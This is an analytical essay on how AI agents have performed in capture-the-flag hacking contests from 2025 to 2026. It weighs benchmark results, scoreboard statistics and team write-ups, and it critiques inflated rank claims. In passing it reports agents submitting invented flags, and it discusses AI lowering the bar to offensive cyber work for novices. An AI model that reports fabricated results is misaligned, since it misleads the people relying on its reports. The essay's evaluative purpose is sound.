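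The best agent solved every challenge that any of the twelve configurations solved. The human teams together solved two more, each of which only one team solved. No agent or human team solved the remaining three challenges.

Tang and colleagues conclude that reverse engineering favours people because the agents' solve rate was 10.47 percentage points lower there. That figure is the sum of the differences on three challenges, so the average gap is 3.5 points. The agents were slightly ahead on one of the three, and on another the gap comes from a single human team. This is hardly a difference, given that there were so few challenges and that the agents' average includes the weakest configurations.

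### Harness and model

The twelve configurations allow the effect of the harness to be compared with that of the model. The table shows how many challenges each one solved, with points in brackets. The numbers of easy, medium and hard solves determine the points.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 (4,900) | 10 (4,300) | 3 (1,100) |
| Claude Code | 11 (4,600) | 8 (3,500) | 3 (1,100) |
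| NYU agent | 7 (3,000) | 4 (1,400) | 3 (1,100) |
| Cybench agent | 3 (900) | 2 (600) | 1 (300) |

Tang and colleagues call the model "the dominant bottleneck" because even the best agent did badly with Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model. But the table shows that the harness had an equally large effect, so a high score required both a strong model and a good harness. Replacing Sonnet with Haiku in the best agent reduces the number of challenges solved by nine, and so does moving Sonnet from the best agent to the Cybench agent.

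The two agents that researchers had designed specifically for these contests did worst. They gave the model a fixed set of custom tools, such as a special command for reading a file in place of the ordinary one. The NYU agent failed both web challenges because its network tool couldn't hold a session open. The proprietary agent and Claude Code let the model type commands into a terminal and install whatever it needed. The proprietary agent's developers believe this helps because ordinary commands appear so often in models' training data.

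The proprietary agent cost roughly four times as much with Opus 4.1 as with Sonnet 4.5 but solved two fewer challenges.

The researchers then asked the proprietary agent's developers to return to its five failed challenges, this time with a person helping. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 points, enough for first place.

One of the two was a program with a graphical window, which the agent couldn't open because its environment had no display. It used its whole budget trying to fix that. The human told it to read the code instead, supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to examine more of the program. The agent did the rest. This shows how little help an agent may need, but the developers already knew which challenges had failed when they stepped in. During a contest, a supervisor has to notice that an agent is stuck while many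 others are still running.

### Players who asked the AI to "solve this"

The 41 students could use the same three models through CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers built to record the conversations. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 students and concluded that the main limit on these teams was often the person rather than the model.

Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". Participants also said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but during the contest they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. Students sent back the output a median of 23 seconds after the AI made a suggestion. A challenge writer who reviewed some of the conversations thought that students often did little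 more than pass commands and output between the AI and the computer.

Students who reported more experience using AI on security problems succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for the others. They also used deliberate prompting techniques far more often. Novice users accounted for 91% of the cases in which the AI refused a request on safety grounds. One of them had asked for a target's social security number.

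Knowledge of security also helped, because experts told the AI what they suspected and gave it the relevant error messages. All the agents failed one firmware challenge, but a team with this knowledge solved the entire first part, which was further than any agent got. Students without this knowledge often followed a wrong idea for a long time, and some just asked again for the flag. But one student with no experience, who used the AI mainly to ask questions, had the second-highest score among players at that level.

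This is good evidence that some people use the same model much better than others, but weaker evidence that bad prompts explain why the best agents beat most human teams. Students using CTFriend had to run commands on their own computers and paste back the results, whereas an agent could run commands and read the results itself hundreds of times. Anthropic had seen the same difference at picoCTF, where Claude's score rose faster once nobody had to copy text back and forth. The autonomous agents also got stuck on wrong ideas, much like the novices.

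The students' experience was self-reported too, and those who had used AI on many security problems may have been better or more motivated players. A fairer test would give some students a chat assistant and others a full agent, and compare similar players.

A later retest by RAND, a research institute, suggests the same conclusion as the campus study but has a similar limitation. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance mostly struggled with a set of offensive security tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which solved each CTF challenge in under an hour. The researchers changed both the model and the person's role, so either could explain the improvement.

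## AI at the hardest contests

Many of the players at the campus contest were beginners. Expert contests are much harder, and Claude solved no challenges at two of them in April 2025. By August 2025, agents were solving some challenges at the DEF CON final, and a year later the organisers let the finalists use as much AI as they liked.

Almost all of the evidence comes from human teams that used agents. It can show that an agent solved a particular expert-level challenge, but not where the agent would have ranked on its own. The exception is the 2026 final of Codegate, a contest in Seoul, where an agent came 18th.

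### Blue Water's agent at LiveCTF

LiveCTF is a side event of the DEF CON final in which one player from each of two teams races to solve a challenge on a livestream. The organisers announce each challenge's category in advance so that teams can pick the right person. They aim for challenges that a top player can solve in under an hour.

SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), written by a member of a rival team, describes how the team Blue Water won the 2025 tournament with the help of an agent. At the start of each match, Blue Water's player launched the agent and then worked on the challenge by hand. The agent solved three of the five challenges on its own. In one match, the player kept working on a challenge after the agent had submitted its flag.

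Blue Water disclosed little about its setup. After rewatching the streams, the rival player concluded that the agent was based on Devin, a commercial AI software engineer, and that about ten copies ran in parallel. Some competitors felt that this bordered on cheating, but the rules allowed it.

For those three challenges, the agent seems to have worked autonomously, since the person at the keyboard was working on a separate attempt. The result is a big change from Claude's in April, though the agents and challenges were different. It also roughly fits Palisade's estimate from March 2025 that agents succeed about half the time on challenges that take people an hour. Five matches are too few to test that estimate, and ten copies of an agent get more attempts than a single copy.

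The player and the agent share credit for the tournament win. Blue Water needed two more wins, and its player might have won some of the other three matches without the agent.

### The rest of the 2025 final

The main event was an attack/defence contest between 12 teams, and language models mattered less there. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), players solved two challenges with major help from language models, but the models weren't particularly useful for the rest. This account is second-hand, since the company's own experience was at a different contest. Wil Gibbs, who played for Shellphish, has also described a finals challenge that was solved with a language model. Shellphish still finished 11th, according to CTFtime.

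One challenge, Jukebooox, simulated a jukebox that played uploaded songs to other devices. The organisers released it in three stages. The first required knowledge of audio modulation. Nobody on the SRLabs author's team knew the subject well enough to write an attack quickly, so the team recorded a rival's working attack from network traffic and replayed it. The second stage drew on research showing that certain sounds can stop a hard disk from writing. The team again started from a rival's song, and understood why it worked only after the contest. In the third stage, players had to write code in a particular musical key.

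Teams could also copy each other's patches, which were public. Some teams hid backdoors in theirs to catch anyone who did.

An agent that could solve every puzzle would therefore still have to watch its rivals, decide which of their attacks to copy, and distrust what they publish. This is a reason to expect attack/defence to be harder for agents, but SRLabs doesn't describe an agent trying and failing to do these things, so its account doesn't test the idea. Parts of the work might even suit a machine, since the SRLabs author's team already used an ordinary script to run its attacks against every rival in each tick and submit the flags.

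### What players say resists a model

In spring 2026, Include Security still thought that AI could not autonomously solve most challenges at DEF CON or at hxp CTF, another expert contest. But it reported that hxp's cryptography challenges from December 2025 were "apparently" solvable by AI alone. The company doesn't name a team that did this, so the claim is closer to a rumour among players than a result.

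It also asked members of Organizers, a team that had come last in the 2025 DEF CON final, what still resists language models. They gave four examples:

- "guessy" challenges, where the solver has to hit on the author's idea and there is little training data to help
- attacks on symmetric ciphers, which have fewer published write-ups than other kinds of cryptography
- the internals of poorly documented software
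- software whose documentation contradicts its source code

In all four cases, a model can't rely on what people have already written, and in the last, that writing is misleading. If this explanation is right, the resistance may be temporary, since every contest produces new write-ups. The players said that challenge authors increasingly have to anticipate what the next model will be able to do.

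Organisers can also put part of a challenge outside the computer. TISC, a contest for individuals, held its 2026 final at DEF CON Singapore, where 50 people had six hours for five challenges. uzyn (2026) writes in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* that the organisers worked hard to make the challenges difficult for language models, particularly Claude Opus and Mythos. Each finalist got a small hardware device that ran a customised chat protocol over Bluetooth. A person has to connect such a device to a computer before an agent can examine it. This makes a fully autonomous entry difficult, but it may do little to stop a person from using an agent on a laptop.

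Debono agrees that very hard challenges are the only ones language models still cannot solve. These accounts are informed opinions, however, because none measures how often agents failed on each kind of challenge.

### A rule on AI at the 2026 qualifier

The contest's new organisers, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, ran the DEF CON qualifier of 22–24 May 2026. Georgia Tech reports that the group had won the previous four finals as Maple Mallard Magistrates.

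The qualifier restricted teams from solving challenges with AI alone and penalised those that did, according to a Korean news report by 이, *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. Teams could still use AI as an assistant. The joint Brazilian team pwn de queijo declared a "HumanLedAi" policy, which allowed AI assistance as long as people led the work.

This rule limits what the scoreboard can show about autonomous agents, because an agent working alone would have competed at a disadvantage. The rule also depends on honest declarations.

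CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), by members of the team pwn de queijo, gives the most detailed account of how a team used agents. About 73 people played for the team, which solved 20 challenges and finished 28th of 686, outside the top 12 that went to the final. The account covers one challenge that the team failed and one that it solved.

### The owl and the pigeons

The failed challenge, night-owl, was a 20-second radio recording. According to its backstory, the signal came from a system that students use to answer quizzes in class. The team worked out how the signal hopped between frequencies and found 68 short tones, which it then had to turn into text.

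One member suggested a way of plotting the frequencies, and the team guessed from the plot that the signal used an alphabet of twenty-something tones. An agent then found that a grid of 32 evenly spaced frequencies fitted best. The team accepted this grid for a while because 32 is a natural size for a computer code. But the fit was weaker than it looked. The grid frequencies were about 392 Hz apart, and the tones typically missed the nearest one by 81.5 Hz, while random tones would have missed by about 113 Hz.

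When the grid produced no readable text, the team gave the problem to agents, which systematically tried different codes, orderings and timings to decode the tones, but none worked. The team learned the answer from another team's solution after the contest. Each tone stood for one character in a much larger alphabet of about 256 tones, and the solver had to discard everything except lower-case letters and underscores.

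Both the people and the agents had been looking in the wrong place. The team assumed that a quiz system must transmit a student's identity and kept searching for one. The team considers night-owl a poor challenge because the signal contradicted the story. That contradiction makes it a good example of what the players from Organizers call guessy. But it is weak evidence of a specifically human advantage, because this team's people failed too and CloudLabs UFSCar doesn't say whether the team that solved it used an agent.

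In the second challenge, rfc1149a, the team received photographs of paper strips with internet traffic printed on them as rows of numbers, supposedly carried by pigeons. The challenge's name refers to an April Fools' proposal for sending data by bird. Many members spent the night typing the numbers by hand and checking each other's work, while others put the pieces of traffic back in order. The strips were missing the part the team needed most, an eight-character login code.

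A graduate named Henrique Marcomini had the idea that solved it. Each piece of internet traffic carries a checksum, a short number calculated from all its contents so that the receiver can detect errors. The checksum was visible and depended partly on the missing characters, so the team could use it to rule out most of the roughly 4.3 billion possible codes.

The date and time in the same message were also missing, and the calculation failed if they were off by even one second. Team members tried twice with the wrong time. Another member then asked an agent to infer the time from other timestamps in the traffic, and its answer narrowed the candidates to a number small enough to test (34,800 in the team's later reconstruction). The team says one worked during the contest, but none did when it tried again in June, possibly because the server had changed.

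An agent supplied the last missing piece of the solution, but only after people had typed in the evidence, found the main idea and narrowed the problem to one question. The challenge involved a long chain of different tasks, which is a common explanation for why agents fail. This team's experience doesn't really test that explanation, because the team never reports giving an agent the whole chain.

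It is also only one team's account of two challenges. CloudLabs UFSCar doesn't explain how the team solved the other 19, and some of those may have been easy for agents. Players tend to write about challenges that were interesting to solve, so write-ups probably overstate how often people were essential. Xiaomi gave the team tokens for its MiMo model, and a team using a stronger model might have had different results.

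### Unlimited AI at the 2026 final

The final in August was again an attack/defence contest, but AI use was reportedly now fully allowed. Blue Water won with 578,103 points, and 0x4b52 came second with 454,797.

Blue Water's win has a simpler explanation than its success with agents a year earlier. It had finished second in 2025, and the team that beat it was now running the contest. Blue Water was also a coalition of six teams. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team, doesn't mention AI in its account of the victory.

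The organisers invented much of what the teams had to work with, including a programming language made of bird emoji, a custom computer architecture, and a version of the internet with its own "bird HTTP" and "bird CSS". Another challenge involved protecting Netscape Navigator, a browser from 1994. A model can't have memorised a write-up for an architecture that nobody outside the organising group has seen. But DEF CON finals had odd challenges before language models were a concern, so the inventions may have had nothing to do with AI. A model can also learn a new language from examples, so novelty alone doesn't guarantee that a challenge will be hard for AI.

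A new rule made interaction between teams more important by letting a team win back part of the points for a stolen flag if it found that flag in its recorded network traffic. A Georgia Tech student built and maintained a service for this during the contest. Finding a known kind of string in recorded traffic is easy to automate, so the rule may not have favoured people over agents.

### An agent among the finalists at Codegate

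The Codegate final took place on 23 and 24 July 2026, two weeks before DEF CON. One entrant was an "AI hacker" that the Korean university KAIST built with the organisers. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes it as an autonomous agent competing as a special guest, which suggests it didn't have to qualify.

The online qualifier for Codegate 2026 had 3,333 participants from 88 countries, and 20 teams reached the general division of the final (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). These teams had 24 hours to capture flags, and an AI agent worked on the same challenges (정, 2026, *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*).

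김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*, reported from the venue that the agent was in seventh place on the first afternoon, though this was only an early snapshot. It finished 18th, ahead of only two or three others, depending on whether it counts as one of the 20 teams. Claude's entry in the Airbnb contest had also ranked higher early on than at the end.

One university's autonomous agent placed 18th, which is the best available evidence of how such an agent ranks against experts in 2026. AI-assisted teams achieved much more impressive results. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) concludes that the agent still couldn't match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. That may be true, but a weak harness or a small budget could also explain its rank.

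The agent's opponents also used AI. 유 reports that the strategy of combining several AI models helped decide who won. BunkyoWesterns, one of the six teams that formed Blue Water at DEF CON the following month, won the contest. The result therefore compares an agent working alone with experts who could direct their own agents, and the agent might have ranked higher against experts who had none.

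## What whole scoreboards show as AI use spread

Everyone at Codegate knew which entrant was the AI agent, but most scoreboards don't show who used AI. The results of whole contests can still show how the field changed as agents improved. At three contests, many more teams solved every challenge in 2026 than in earlier years. AI is the most likely main cause, but nobody has published enough about how the teams found their flags to prove it.

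### Fifty perfect scores at picoCTF

The longest record comes from picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares its results from 2021 to 2026, focusing on the teams ranked 6th to 50th, serious competitors just below the top.

| Year | Length | Hard challenges solved by ranks 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Leading teams finished within 24 hours |
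|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 days | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 14 days | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 14 days | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 14 days | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 10 days | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 10 days | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. The fastest finished in under eight hours.

The table doesn't show a steady trend, although Kearns and colleagues describe a shift that began in 2023 and then accelerated. The share of hard solves that came within the first 24 hours rose from 2023 on, but the leading teams solved a smaller share of the hard challenges in 2025 than in 2024, and the gap between 1st and 50th place stayed the same. (The 2022 gap isn't directly comparable because that year's contest had an expanded set of challenges.) The change in 2026 is much clearer than any before it.

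The median time before any team solved a hard challenge also changed abruptly, from about 40 minutes in both 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The mean in 2026 was 29 minutes, so a few hard challenges must have taken much longer to solve than the rest.

These times depend only on the fastest team on each challenge. Among 2,978 teams, a few with good agents could have produced the whole drop from 40 minutes to 5, even if no other team had changed how it played.

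The change went well beyond a handful of teams. The average solve rate for hard challenges across the whole field rose from 5–7% to above 18%. Half of the US middle- and high-school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about a fifth the year before. Nearly 25% of active first-time players solved three or more, compared with 6% in 2021.

### Returning players who lost ground

Kearns and colleagues also followed accounts that entered picoCTF more than once. Of 800 players who competed in both 2021 and 2022, 84% improved their score percentile, compared with 41% of 3,824 players whose second contest came after 2023.

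They suggest two explanations. The rest of the field may have improved so much that returning players had to get much better just to keep their place. Or returning players may have relied on AI and learned less.

The percentiles fit the first explanation better. A player who let an agent do the work should have gained places, whatever the effect on their own skill. The players who fell behind more likely didn't use agents, or used them badly, and were overtaken by newcomers with agents.

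The comparison behind the 43-point difference is also too weak to be good evidence that AI stops people from learning. The earlier group comes from a single pair of years, and 2022 was unusual. The later group may include many people who returned in 2024 or 2025, when the top of the scoreboard still looked normal. Kearns and colleagues themselves think it highly probable that the later group was broader and less specialised.

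### Sixteen full clears at BSidesSF

BSides San Francisco runs a contest of easy to medium difficulty, with $1,500 for first place. In 2025, only the winning team came anywhere near solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and at least 25 teams solved even the least-solved challenge, according to Include Security, whose author played in both years.

The author finished fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. So the author set up Claude Code on a virtual machine with common hacking tools, gave it a short prompt for each challenge, and occasionally steered it. This setup, which used a $100-a-month subscription, could solve almost every challenge but was too slow to reach the top ten.

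According to the same account, the top ten teams had automated the whole process. Their software watched the contest site for new challenges, started several agents on each one, and submitted any flag that appeared in the output. The winning team ran different models in parallel. GPT-5.4-mini finished the easiest challenges quickly, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slower but better at difficult ones. Another model coordinated the agents by passing discoveries between them. When an agent got stuck, the coordinator sent it a new prompt with the others' findings.

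The winners published their agent, which is good evidence of how they played. The author doesn't give a basis for saying that the other nine teams were fully automated.

Many players were already using AI at BSidesSF in 2025, when the author saw ChatGPT open on almost half of the players' screens. It solved the easy challenges, which left people more time for the hard ones. The teams were still spread out on the scoreboard, so wider use of AI can't explain the change by itself. By 2026, the models could also solve the hard challenges, without a person passing messages back and forth.

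### Agents on the leading corporate teams

Hack The Box runs a yearly contest for companies' security teams, now called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Its *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in 2026, 54 teams had set up 93 accounts specifically for AI agents, though only 46 of those accounts were active.

Agent accounts were much more common near the top of the scoreboard. Of the top 25 teams, 17 (68%) had one, compared with 16 of the next 75 (21%). The number of full clears rose from two in 2024 and three in 2025 to 15 in 2026. Only eight of the top 25 teams had no agent account, so at least seven of the 15 teams with a full clear must have had one.

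But the agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. These figures probably greatly understate AI's share, because a player who runs an agent and submits the flag from a personal account counts as a human.

The 17 teams also don't show that agents make a team better, because strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. Hack The Box acknowledges that the association doesn't prove causation, but it still claims in the headline above the finding that AI "amplified prepared teams".

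The company's figures on speed are even weaker evidence that AI caused the change. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the contest in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. About 80% of the improvement had happened by the 2025 contest, when only three teams solved everything. If newer agents caused the jump in full clears, most of the gain in speed must have come from something else, or from an earlier and more limited use of AI.

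### Could something else explain it?

Easier challenges could produce almost all of these results. Kearns and colleagues say that picoCTF's difficulty stayed the same, but this is the organisers' own judgement, unsupported by measurements. Kearns and colleagues also say that similar challenges used to go unsolved for days, but in their own data the mean time to the first solve was about five hours in 2021.

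Include Security likewise says that the BSidesSF challenges weren't much easier. Hack The Box is less clear, warning that the mix of challenges changed but also calling the difficulty comparable. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that the number of challenges grew, which should have made solving all of them harder.

This evidence isn't conclusive for any one contest. But for easier challenges to explain the overall pattern, three groups of organisers would have had to make their challenges much easier in the same year, which seems unlikely. The contests aren't a random sample, though, because people are more likely to write about a contest in which something striking happened.

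The shorter contest doesn't explain picoCTF's results. The contest went from 14 days to 10 in 2025, a year before the break in the results, and less time should reduce the number of solves.

Leaked flags are also a poor explanation for the fast solves in 2026. According to Kearns and colleagues, leaks usually produce a late burst of solves among lower-ranked teams. The fast solves in 2026 began as soon as the contest opened and were concentrated among the top-ranked teams.

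Stronger players are harder to rule out as an explanation. Kearns and colleagues argue that a more talented field would have improved across the board, whereas returning players did worse than before. But their measure for returning players is a percentile, which talented newcomers would have lowered. The size of the change is a better reason to doubt this explanation. The share of US school teams that solved a hard challenge more than doubled in one year, and it is hard to see where so many talented pupils would have come from.

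Hack The Box lists four more possible causes: better preparation, reusable tools, familiarity with its platform, and deeper specialist knowledge. All of these probably helped, and they could explain much of the gain in speed between 2024 and 2025. But they tend to build up gradually, so they are a less convincing explanation for a sudden jump from three full clears to 15.

### What the timing supports

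Players generally date the change to early 2026. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026) recalls that nearly all of sylvie's friends reacted to that year's DiceCTF qualifier by saying a team could no longer place well without letting AI solve at least some challenges. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) also reports that players noticed a sudden improvement around January and February. At DiceCTF, some teams openly credited their agents with being first to solve medium-difficulty challenges.

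picoCTF opened on 9 March, a few weeks after this. A member of the team that won it, cold (2026), in *PicoCTF 2026*, writes that AI solved all of the challenges automatically in a very short time. That is direct evidence for the first-placed team, though not for the other 49 with perfect scores.

In earlier years of the same contest, CTFAgent solved under half of the 2024 challenges, and Claude solved about three-quarters of the 2025 ones with some human help. The agents, the challenges and the amount of help all differed, so these numbers don't measure a rate of progress. They do show how gradual improvement in agents could suddenly change the top of the scoreboard. As long as agents missed the hardest challenges, the leading teams needed people to solve them, and differences between those people affected the scores. Once an agent could solve every challenge, every team with a good agent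 could get a perfect score.

Macaulay and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement more to larger context windows than to any one new model. The first widely used models could take in about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), often too little for a whole challenge. By early 2026, some models could take in close to a million, enough for the challenge, its source code and a long record of tool output. This explanation is plausible, but models and harnesses were also improving in other ways, and players' impressions aren't enough to separate the effects. Researchers could test it by running the same model on the same challenges with different limits on the context window.

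The organisers of a university contest for beginners told Macaulay and colleagues that language models weren't much help and that no AI policy was needed. Afterwards, Macaulay's team ran an agent they had built, which started a separate solver for each challenge and solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes. So agents could produce times like those at picoCTF, at least on easy challenges.

Together, the evidence makes AI the best explanation for most of the jump in full clears, but it doesn't show what share of the teams used agents or how much of the work their members did themselves.

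### Records that would settle the question

The missing evidence is a record of how each team found each flag. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that picoCTF doesn't log the tools people use on their own computers. Tang and colleagues had records of how players used AI, but only for a few dozen students.

A large contest could ask every team to declare whether a person, a person with an AI assistant or an agent found each flag. The organisers could then check some declarations against the agents' logs. If AI caused the change, teams that didn't use it should still solve the hard challenges about as often and as quickly as similar teams did in 2025. If those teams improved just as much, easier challenges or better players would be the more likely cause.

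Even if teams declare their AI use honestly, strong teams might be more likely to use agents. Organisers could partly correct for this by comparing each team's results before and after it adopted agents. The most direct check on difficulty would be to have experienced players who hadn't seen either year's challenges solve hard ones from both years in a supervised room without AI.

Players may also have reasons to lie, especially if the rules restrict AI. According to Macaulay and colleagues, the organisers of the 2026 RITSEC CTF gathered evidence by requiring write-ups from teams eligible for prizes, interviewing the top teams about the hardest challenges, and looking for the kind of invented flags that models submit.

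Macaulay and colleagues think a team can't write a convincing explanation of a solution it doesn't understand. But cold published detailed explanations of picoCTF's hardest cryptography and web challenges, both of which AI had solved. A good write-up may show that somebody understood the solution afterwards, but not who found it. An interview has a similar limitation, though it is harder to fake. Invented flags, as in the cases picoCTF disqualified in 2026, are strong evidence of an unsupervised agent, but they expose only careless users.

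The RITSEC organisers used solve times only to decide which teams to look at more closely. This was sensible because the best human teams had kept up with the agents during the opening minutes of Palisade's March 2025 contest, and a team that wants to hide its agent can wait an hour before submitting a flag.

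## What a rank on a live scoreboard measures

A rank is a team's position relative to the other teams at one moment. It depends on how good the agent was, but also on who else signed up, how the organisers broke ties, when the operator stopped the agent, how many copies of it ran and how people helped it. News reports often leave out these details and give only a single percentage.

### Registered teams and active teams

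To turn a rank into a percentage, a writer has to divide it by a number of teams. Many teams register for a contest and never solve anything, so there are two obvious numbers to choose from:

| Entry | Final rank | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20th | 20 ÷ 403 = top 5% | 20 ÷ 158 = top 13% |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | 859 ÷ 8,129 = top 11% | 859 ÷ 3,994 = top 22% |
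| Claude, picoCTF 2025 | 297th | 297 ÷ 10,460 = top 3% | 297 ÷ 6,533 = top 5% |

All six percentages are correct. Petrov and Volkov give both kinds for CAI, but their abstract includes only the more favorable ones, "top-5%" and "top-10%". The "top-10%" figure slightly overstates CAI's rank, because the top 10% of 8,129 teams ends at 812th place.

The percentage of registered teams that an agent beat is not much use for judging skill, because it counts teams that never played. The percentage of active teams is a better default because it includes only teams that at least got started. A comparison with people should also leave out the other AI teams. In the AI vs. Humans contest, 19 of the 152 active human teams finished ahead of CAI, so it beat 87.5% of them.

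These figures compare teams, not individual people. Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI at Cyber Apocalypse "outperforms 90% humans", but the 8,129 teams had 18,369 players, and a team's rank doesn't show how good each member was. Among active teams, the figure would be 78%.

Counting only active teams, rather than all registered teams, multiplies the agent's percentage by 2.6 at AI vs. Humans, by 2.0 at Cyber Apocalypse and by 1.6 at picoCTF. Percentages based on registered teams therefore inflate an agent's standing most in contests where the largest share of teams solved nothing.

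Details also get lost when people retell a result. Kearns and colleagues write that the top AI team finished "just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams". That team, CAI, finished 20th, and the 403 included the AI teams. Hack The Box had already made both mistakes in its own article. The Decoder's headline was that AI agents "outperform human teams", which is true of most human teams in that contest, but 19 of them beat every agent.

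### Teams that barely played

Casual entrants can make even a weak agent rank well. Palisade's React&Plan agent solved only two challenges at Cyber Apocalypse but finished ahead of 61% of the registered teams. Of the teams that solved at least one challenge, 80% beat it.

An agent that solves one easy challenge ranks above every team that solves none. A single solve would have beaten 61% of registered teams at AI vs. Humans, 51% at Cyber Apocalypse and 38% at picoCTF, and 67% of registered human teams at NeuroGrid.

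"Active" also has no fixed meaning. Help Net Security reports that the analysis of NeuroGrid covers every team that attempted a challenge. Palisade's figure for its own contest includes only teams that solved at least one, but that still counts teams that solved the easiest challenge and left.

A percentile rank doesn't account for how strong the competing teams are, no matter which teams are counted. Claude's top 22% finish in Airbnb's contest for technology companies may well be a better result than its top 3% finish in picoCTF, which is mainly for students.

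### Ties broken by speed

At AI vs. Humans, CAI and Imperturbable both solved 19 challenges, but CAI ranked higher because it was faster. CAI placed 20th, in the top 13% of active teams, and Imperturbable placed 33rd, in the top 21%.

A ranking can exclude speed by giving all tied teams the average of their places. Fourteen teams had 19 solves and took places 20 to 33, so each would be ranked 26.5, or in the top 17%. Speed still matters, because a faster attacker leaves defenders less time to respond, but a report can give it separately.

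### Peak rank and final rank

An operator who stops an agent early has two ranks to report, the highest one it reached and the one it had when the contest ended. They can be very far apart:

| Entry | Highest reported rank | Final rank | Time the agent ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 6th | 20th | 3 of 48 hours |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 22nd | 859th | 3 of about 120 hours |
| CAI, Dragos | 1st | 6th | 24 of 48 hours |
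| CAI, Pointer Overflow | 14th | 21st | 24 hours, from day 51 of 64 |
| Claude, Airbnb | 4th | 39th | Not stated |

CAI's final rank at Cyber Apocalypse probably understates what it could have done, since another 117 hours could only have added flags. But its peak rank is a poor estimate of where it would have finished, because many human teams had barely started after three hours and an agent solves the challenges it finds easy first. Claude kept running at Airbnb and still fell 35 places. CAI might also have fallen if its operators had left it running, though probably not as far as 859th.

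A peak rank is also only the highest position a team held during a contest, and every team has one. The lead changed hands easily in the scores that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded at Dragos. Among the eventual top ten, two human teams were tied for the lead after one hour, a third team, the eventual winner, led after two, and CAI led after seven.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use these peak ranks to claim a 99% average for CAI across five contests. The final ranks and the field sizes from their own table give an average of about 94%. That figure still includes NeuroGrid, where CAI played only against other AI teams, and counts registered teams wherever the number of active teams is missing.

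The original average also seems to contain a mistake. The table lists 163 teams for AI vs. Humans, so CAI's sixth place there means it outperformed 96.3% of teams, but the lowest of the five peaks is given as 97.8%. The average may use the 403 registered teams for this event instead.

### One agent, many copies

A contest may limit a human team to five people, as Airbnb's did, without limiting how many copies of a model an AI team can run. An AI team that runs one copy per challenge can finish the whole board in the time the slowest challenge takes, whereas a single copy taking the challenges in order needs the sum of all the solving times.

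In the campus contest at William & Mary, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 spent about 3.9 hours in total on the 17 challenges, based on the average times Tang and colleagues give for each category. With 17 copies running at once, it would have finished in 19 to 95 minutes, depending on how long the slowest challenge took. Its ability and the challenges it solved would have been the same, but it would have done much better in any tie-break on speed.

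A fair comparison of speed lets both sides work in parallel, or neither. In an early test on 11 practice machines at Hack The Box, CAI took 27 hours in total, while the fastest people on each machine took 16. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that CAI could have attacked all the machines in parallel and finished within six hours, "much faster" than the 16 hours. But people can work in parallel too, and the longest human time on any one machine was 6 hours and 16 minutes, against 5 hours and 56 minutes for CAI. The two sides are nearly equal if both work in parallel, and the people are much faster if neither does.

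One person can run many copies of an agent. If 0ca had run four agents on every NeuroGrid challenge, that would have been 144 runs.

All those runs cost money. Debono, whose security firm sponsors contests, complains that AI has made them "pay-to-win". *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player from a top international team, argues that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill cleanly. But the same player finished a 48-hour solo contest in two hours in 2021, so a very fast win doesn't prove that the winner used an agent.

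Whether the copies make a comparison unfair depends on the comparison's purpose. A rank that includes them is relevant to how dangerous the model is, because an attacker could run them too, but it is misleading as evidence that the model is more skilled than a person.

### A person who restarts the agent

Encouraging an agent that has given up, as 0ca did at NeuroGrid, adds no security knowledge but can change the score a lot.

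Suppose that an agent finds a certain flag in 30% of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^k

If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 66% in three attempts and 83% in five. Even with a 5% chance per attempt, it has a 79% chance of solving the challenge within 30 attempts. Extra attempts help less in practice, because an agent that misunderstands a challenge tends to repeat the mistake, but they still help.

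Agents can fairly retry, as human teams do constantly, but the claim of autonomy depends on who decides to retry. Restarts are part of the agent if the harness restarts every failed run by itself, but a person who picks the runs that looked promising deserves some of the credit.

### Results that stay unpublished

Anthropic entered its 2025 contests quietly but published all seven results, including the zeros. If it had published only the three in which Claude reached the top quarter, nobody outside the company would have noticed that the other four were missing.

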